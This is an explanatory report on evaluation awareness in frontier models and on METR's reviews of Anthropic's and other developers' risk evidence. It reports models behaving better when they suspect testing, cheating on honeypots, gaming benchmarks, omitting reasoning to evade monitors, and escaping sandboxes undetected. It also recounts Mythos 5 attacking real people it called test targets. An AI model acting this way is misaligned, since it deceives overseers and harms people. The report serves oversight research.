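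Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. A model may suspect a test without writing this in its reasoning. Whether or not it writes the suspicion down, it may act on it or carry on as it would have anyway. Counting the remarks about tests in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't show how many tests it recognised, or how many it treated differently.

### Suspecting a test and saying so

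In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put evaluation awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in some experimental models. Developers had trained these experimental models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and the models sometimes reasoned about what the grader wanted. By May 2026, according to Apollo Research, system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported that models had speculated about being in a test.

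Models do not mention every test they can recognise. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An assessor who reads only what the model writes will therefore miss most of the cases where it recognises a test. The gap does not prove that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything, since a model may recognise a test and have no reason to mention it.

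Anthropic has searched models' activations for signs that they recognise a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used probes trained to detect signs of awareness and a tool that puts activations into words. Apollo Research reports that these methods found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model wrote down its awareness 0.8% of the time. With a newer technique for translating activations into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time in a model that had not mentioned it. These methods can be wrong, and researchers have no independent record of a model's suspicions to check them against.

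### What UK AISI and Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5.2

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

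The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It does not measure how often the model concluded that it was in one, or how often it changed its behaviour. The figure also comes from a single test. A model that considered the possibility just as often during ordinary work would be suspicious but unable to tell tests from real use, so it could not behave well only in tests. To distinguish suspicion from recognition, an assessor needs the same figure for real use.

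Anthropic's figures from November come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the company got them. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the signs of awareness are weak or unconnected to anything the model did, while scores of 6 or more mean that they are connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

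Even so, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because the 43% covers choices as different as adding a sentence to a reply and refraining from sabotage. A judge may also link a choice to awareness when the model would have made the same choice anyway.

| Model | What researchers counted | Result |
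|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations it correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed awareness | 2.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Awareness found only in its internals | 6.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Awareness it wrote down | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Runs of one UK AISI test in which it considered that it might be in an evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's transcripts in which a judge connected awareness to a choice | 43% |

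The rows measure different things in different tests, so they can't show how fast awareness has grown. The clearest evidence of growth comes from comparisons that use one method on several models, such as Anthropic's, in which the figure rose from 32% to 43%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because Anthropic's alignment assessment found none, but evaluation awareness could distort such an assessment.

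### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can check this directly by changing only whether a model recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by editing o3's reasoning text partway through. When they removed passages about being in an evaluation, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the editing had merely confused the model, both kinds of edit would probably have changed its behaviour in the same direction, so the results are fairly good evidence that recognising the test made o3 behave better, though it didn't eliminate the misbehaviour.

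Editing the text does not remove recognition that a model never writes down. Anthropic therefore used a technique called steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It found patterns in the models' activations that represented evaluation awareness and suppressed them while the models worked. According to Apollo Research, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased, which suggests that the models' good behaviour in ordinary tests depended partly on recognising them. However, a pattern associated with tests may also represent something else, such as general caution, and a less cautious model would behave worse whether or not it suspected a test. Suppressing an unrelated pattern for comparison helps to rule this out.

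A simpler method is to tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a honeypot, a test that offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the result is probably relevant to Mythos 5.2 too.

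The experiment took a couple of days and used one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have improved more at spotting honeypots than in honesty. It had cheated in only about 10% of runs across a larger set of honeypots, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5.

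An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a different pattern. It compared six models' choices in long test tasks, where they ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles, with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the objective shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly.

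These results may conflict less than they seem to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, so the model could make a fair guess at what the testers wanted to see. If the change came from guessing the objective, assessors should worry less about whether a model suspects it is being tested and more about whether it can work out what counts as passing.

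Recognising a test can also make a model look more capable or more dangerous. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was in and obtained the protected answers. This inflates the score even though the model isn't hiding bad behaviour. A model can also mistake real life for a test, which can cause real harm. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation, through software they worked on.

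Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. A model's belief that it is only being tested may therefore be as much an excuse for bad behaviour as a cause of it. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

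Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes two competing explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same clean test results.

### How much a clean record is worth

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a badly behaved model fails 40% of the tests it does not recognise but only 2% of those it does. If it recognises 10% of tests, its chance of passing any one of them is

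0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.638

and its chance of passing 20 independent tests is 0.638 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 8,000. If it recognises 96% of tests, its chance of passing one rises to 0.9648, and it passes all 20 about half the time.

Now suppose an assessor thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the model is badly behaved, and that a well-behaved model would pass every test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a clean record is badly behaved is

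0.10 × q / (0.10 × q + 0.90)

where q is a badly behaved model's chance of passing all 20.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a bad model passes all 20 | Suspicion after 20 passes (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.012% | 0.0014% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 96% | 49% | 5.1% |

If a model recognises 10% of tests, twenty passes remove nearly all of the assessor's suspicion, but if it recognises 96%, they only halve it. At the higher rate, the assessor would need about 250 passes to get as much reassurance as 20 give at the lower rate, and running more tests would add little if the model could recognise them all by the same feature.

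The example uses 96% as the rate at which the model recognises a test and behaves accordingly, but the UK AISI figure it borrows is the rate at which a model considered that it might be in a test. The measured effects on behaviour are also smaller than the example's invented drop from 40% to 2%. At o3's measured rates, a model would pass 20 independent tests about 1 time in 250 with its remarks about evaluations removed, and 1 time in 17 with them left in. Recognising tests helped it, but assessors would still usually have caught it. Fable 5.2's figures are more worrying, because it would pass 20 such tests about 1 time in 4,000 at a cheating rate of 34%, but nearly 1 time in 4 at a rate of 7%.

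Evaluation awareness mostly weakens the evidence from passed tests, and affects the evidence from failed tests much less. In the example, a single failure proves that the model is not well-behaved, however many tests it recognises, because a well-behaved model never fails. Real models also fail for innocent reasons, so a single failure is not conclusive for them.

### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data and unrealistic responses from a simulated tool can give a test away. Evaluators can fix such flaws, but they have to keep doing so as models get better at noticing them. A honeypot is also suspicious by design, because people seldom give an AI system an easy chance to do something terrible.

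Fully realistic tests have their own dangers. Connecting a test to the real internet makes it more convincing but also allows the model to attack somebody, as Mythos 5 tried to do. If evaluators build a perfect imitation instead, they may give models better grounds for assuming that real people are simulated.

Developers can also build tests from records of real use, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" alongside ordinary tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Such tests should look more like ordinary work, but outsiders rarely have the records, and ordinary work seldom includes the high-stakes opportunities to misbehave that safety assessors most want to test.

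### Apollo Research's case for looking inside

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every result from black-box access. Even the raw chain of thought wouldn't show awareness that a model doesn't write down, like Mythos Preview's, and safety training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect awareness or deliberate underperformance, even if the model rarely mentions tests. It expects activations to be harder to disguise through training than a model's words.

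It also recommends giving outside evaluators the raw reasoning text, the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company uses steering to make a model less aware of tests, its outside evaluators should get an equivalent. More generally, they should have whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

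This demand for equal access is the strongest part of the argument. Anthropic evidently thought steering was worth doing on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and an outsider who can't do it is running a weaker test of the same model. The claim that awareness affects every black-box result goes further than the evidence, since Hsu and Arnesen found that merely announcing an evaluation changed little. Apollo Research would also benefit from the access it recommends, which is a reason to check its reasoning, but the experiments on o3, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did need more than black-box access.

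Developers mainly object that sharing activations and gradients is a security risk, since every outside organisation that holds them is another target for thieves. Apollo Research replies that developers can give deeper access and still protect their intellectual property and security if the work takes place in isolated environments. It leaves the technical details to future research, but says that building these environments has to start now. Until they exist, a developer's reluctance to hand over activations is understandable.

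The objection has less force against steering. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and let the evaluator test a version with the patterns for test recognition already suppressed. The evaluator would see only what the model wrote and did, which would reveal far less about the model's design than raw activations would. But the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had found the right patterns and suppressed them.

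The methods would still be unreliable with better access. Companies had started using simple probes in their products by May, according to Taylor and colleagues, but a probe that finds no sign that a model is aware of a test may have missed it.

### Readable reasoning

Assessors who can't look inside a model can still learn a lot from its reasoning text, especially when the model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem. METR studied models that used clues to answer questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. The same should apply to recognising a test, provided that doing so takes the model some effort.

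Models can now solve harder mathematics problems without writing out any steps. In UK AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 points out that UK AISI tested this only under explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models leave content out in real use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them they were being monitored.

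A monitor that sees only a model's actions is a weaker substitute. Researchers asked models to escape the least protected of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to limit what a model can reach. Of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which UK AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, had a rate of 32%, so the rate has not risen steadily. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. UK AISI tested a version of it without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

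UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they expected in May.

Developers largely agree. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), by Jakub Pachocki and a team at OpenAI, traces the problem to ordinary ways of improving models. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture can let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The team calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects reasoning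 text to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra by reading its reasoning. It proposes that developers regularly publish a few standard indicators, which would let outside evaluators track the decline and give companies more reason to slow it. An assessor who knew how much a model could work out without writing down its reasoning could also better judge how much to trust written reasoning that never mentions a test.

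## METR's growing access to Anthropic and other developers

How much an assessor can trust a model's reasoning text depends on how the developer trained the model, and outsiders can't learn that by questioning the model. When METR tested GPT-5, it had to take OpenAI's word on this. Since August 2025, METR has been seeking more direct access to such evidence, mainly at Anthropic. It began by reviewing the company's risk reports, in which a developer argues how dangerous its own models are. A year later, METR staff were working inside the company. As METR's access grew, readers of its reports could sometimes check less of the evidence themselves.

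### The 2025 pilot review

Anthropic's pilot risk report, from the summer of 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as Claude Opus 4 poisoning the training data of its successors, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. More generally, it claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

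METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the evidence Anthropic shared. From 20 August, a small METR team could read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from alignment tests. Anthropic also let METR talk with Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint. METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had completed for GPT-5.

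METR's most useful question was about training pressure on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to leave out bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but if METR had accepted it, the published report would have been more reassuring than the facts justified.

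METR also tried to check the company's answers against what its staff believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist. This is a weak check, because if one in five knowledgeable employees knew of a false answer, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time.

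METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down, though METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. Anthropic fixed many of them, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

Readers could check a fair amount themselves. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR had read the redacted text and confirmed that the redactions were fairly small and reasonably justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also gave readers some information about the redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR published its checklist questions but could not publish the answers. Anthropic had a right to review METR's text before publication and made no changes.

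### A sound conclusion from inadequate evidence

In March 2026, METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted copy when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but its next review, in May, was much harsher.

METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Some of its evidence came from a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, too few answer levels and poorly framed questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

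Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The mistake was small, but each answer matters in a small survey, and someone with only the published summary could hardly have noticed it.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might contribute to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up research, even before it fully automated any of it. METR's later work inside Anthropic was largely about this possibility.

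METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. An absence of public reports is informative only if the public has been using a model for a while, so it could not have helped anyone judge Opus 4.6 before release, and it cannot help with a model that a company does not release.

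The February report had no redactions for METR to comment on. But METR (2026) noted in an updated version of the review that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers of a report with no redactions may therefore still be missing much of the evidence behind it. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

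METR published both versions of its review and recommended the first, which covers Anthropic's original report. METR had been less open in 2025, when it told readers how many problems its earlier review had listed but published only its review of the corrected report.

### Four companies and their internal models

When METR reviews a risk report, it checks an argument chosen by the developer. In a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead set the question itself, asking whether AI agents already in use inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February.

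Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) summarises the findings.

| | Main evidence | Finding |
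|---|---|---|
| Means: what could agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and companies' accounts of how they used agents | Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth |
| Motive: would they try? | Public and private incident reports, cheating in METR's tests, and information about training | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
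| Opportunity: would safeguards stop them? | Information about model architecture, companies' statements about training, and details of monitoring | Models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, which monitors could read, but the monitors varied in quality |

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

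The confidential information strengthened part of this conclusion. Someone testing a model through an API can't rule out that it does long reasoning in its internal states. METR learned enough about the architectures to rule this out for each company's most capable model. But it still had to take the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look readable.

According to METR's *Updates*, METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents and found new weaknesses at both companies.

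#### What the companies could keep out

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its confidential information METR could make public, and could have details removed or anonymized. No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. Each company received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

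METR acknowledged weaknesses in this arrangement. It disclosed a redaction only if it considered the redacted information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it omitted some interesting supporting details without telling readers. A company could also withdraw from the pilot without a public announcement at any point before it approved the release of its information.

Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. If companies with the worst results are the most likely to withdraw, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is. The option to withdraw may still have been worth offering if some of the four would have refused to join without it.

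METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced its choices, including letting them leave quietly. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a weak and marginal criticism is ordinary editorial caution. Avoiding comparisons hurt readers more, because they could not learn which company monitored its agents worst. As a result, that company faced little public pressure to improve.

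Even so, METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the report, but it could not say this about Anthropic six months later.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. People had already tried to estimate this from public figures. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, which outsiders could not check. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's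 assumptions and conclusion.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the much fuller evidence METR had by November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

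Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves. In this one respect, it had less access than in the spring pilot.

#### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite benchmark score. Its main estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

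The unreleased models helped METR tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose scores jumped by 10 points when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. If this was a one-off, later models would go back to gaining 10 points a year, but if the pace had changed, they would keep gaining 19 points a year. METR could distinguish these cases only by using models from after the jump, and Anthropic had never released some of those. METR dated each unreleased model to when most employees could start using it.

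Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that including the additional internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that nobody could still argue for a single jump after that. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. METR seems to have been a little more cautious. According to Brinsa, the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible.

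The confidence interval covers errors in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficulty varies between benchmark tasks. Under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to time horizons applies here too, because whether 10 points near the top of an index equal 10 points lower down is partly a modelling choice. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming saturated.

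METR got a figure of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

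#### Why METR credited AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the contributions simply add up, doubling the pace adds a year's worth of progress each year, and AI would supply nearly ten months of it. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

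Some of the evidence for this is public. One researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take up to two days, so colleagues skipped some experiments, but with AI they were trying far more ideas. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

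AI was still mainly helping people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

A twelvefold increase in people's speed may seem inconsistent with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two can go together. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) Developers improve models by using more computing power and by finding better algorithms. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and m the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so that the old pace of progress is c + m. If the pace doubles while c stays the same, the new growth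 rate of algorithmic efficiency, m′, is

m′ = 2(c + m) − c = c + 2m

and therefore

m′ / m = 2 + c / m

If computing power had been growing half as fast as algorithmic efficiency, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast as before, or three times as fast if the two had been growing at the same rate. Cotra gives a range of roughly two to three times, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

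Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

Without extra computing power, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would need to have increased perhaps tenfold by now.

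That is close to the twelvefold increase that staff reported, but both numbers are very rough. The calculation can't show that AI caused the acceleration, because it assumes this and then works out how much AI must have helped. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for crediting AI.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. METR was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

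Sorted by the question it helps to answer, the evidence was roughly as follows:

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The trend in benchmark scores, including unreleased models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of this is due to AI? | Some interview comments, the staff polls and METR's guess of 80% | Most of METR's reasons for the guess |
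| Will it continue? | Early signs that AI could soon contribute more by itself | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he made the same argument for them and said the details were commercially sensitive.

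There is a decent safety argument for withholding some information. If accelerating AI research is dangerous, publishing what made it possible would probably spread the danger. This clearly justifies withholding descriptions of new training methods. The argument is less convincing for a single figure on how much algorithms improved in a year, because competitors would learn from it how well Anthropic was doing but not how to catch up.

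METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra considers the study of loss-of-control risk still immature and without settled methods. An investor can put some trust in a financial auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice because auditors follow known rules, but METR had no comparable rules to follow.

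METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence would have let other experts find out whether they agreed with METR's interpretation, but because of this uncertainty, it probably would not have settled how fast Anthropic was moving.

METR's disclosures about its own work give readers some grounds for trust. As usual, it took no payment, and it used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also revealed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have shown how the company divided its computing power between improving models and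 making them safe. In the spring pilot, a company could have withdrawn entirely without readers finding out.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is only modest confirmation, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a reputation for fast progress may attract investors as well as regulators. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gave it a reason for restraint.

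### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research.

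In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

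The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Only someone with both versions could have spotted the difference between them, so this is probably the clearest public benefit of METR's deeper access. The review came out on 5 November, about three months after the report it corrected.

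Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but the assessment doesn't establish it. METR's range goes down to 1.3. The threshold also compares progress with the fastest rate Anthropic had previously sustained, whereas METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that progress in that period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

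Expecting its progress to double is enough for Anthropic to meet the threshold, so the company did not need to observe a doubling. Cotra reports that in the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included details of forecasts, so outsiders could not check how soon the company expected the doubling.

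### The terms of October 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators inside frontier companies. On 15 October, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It therefore wants evaluators to see the unpublished information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

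Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, sets out the main terms:

- Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.
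- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto publication.
- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Its examples are customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures.
- METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

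Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR's researchers are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them.

The October terms seem to limit redaction much more tightly than the terms of the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. METR had begun that assessment in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. If the October terms apply to METR's next assessment, readers may see more of the evidence.

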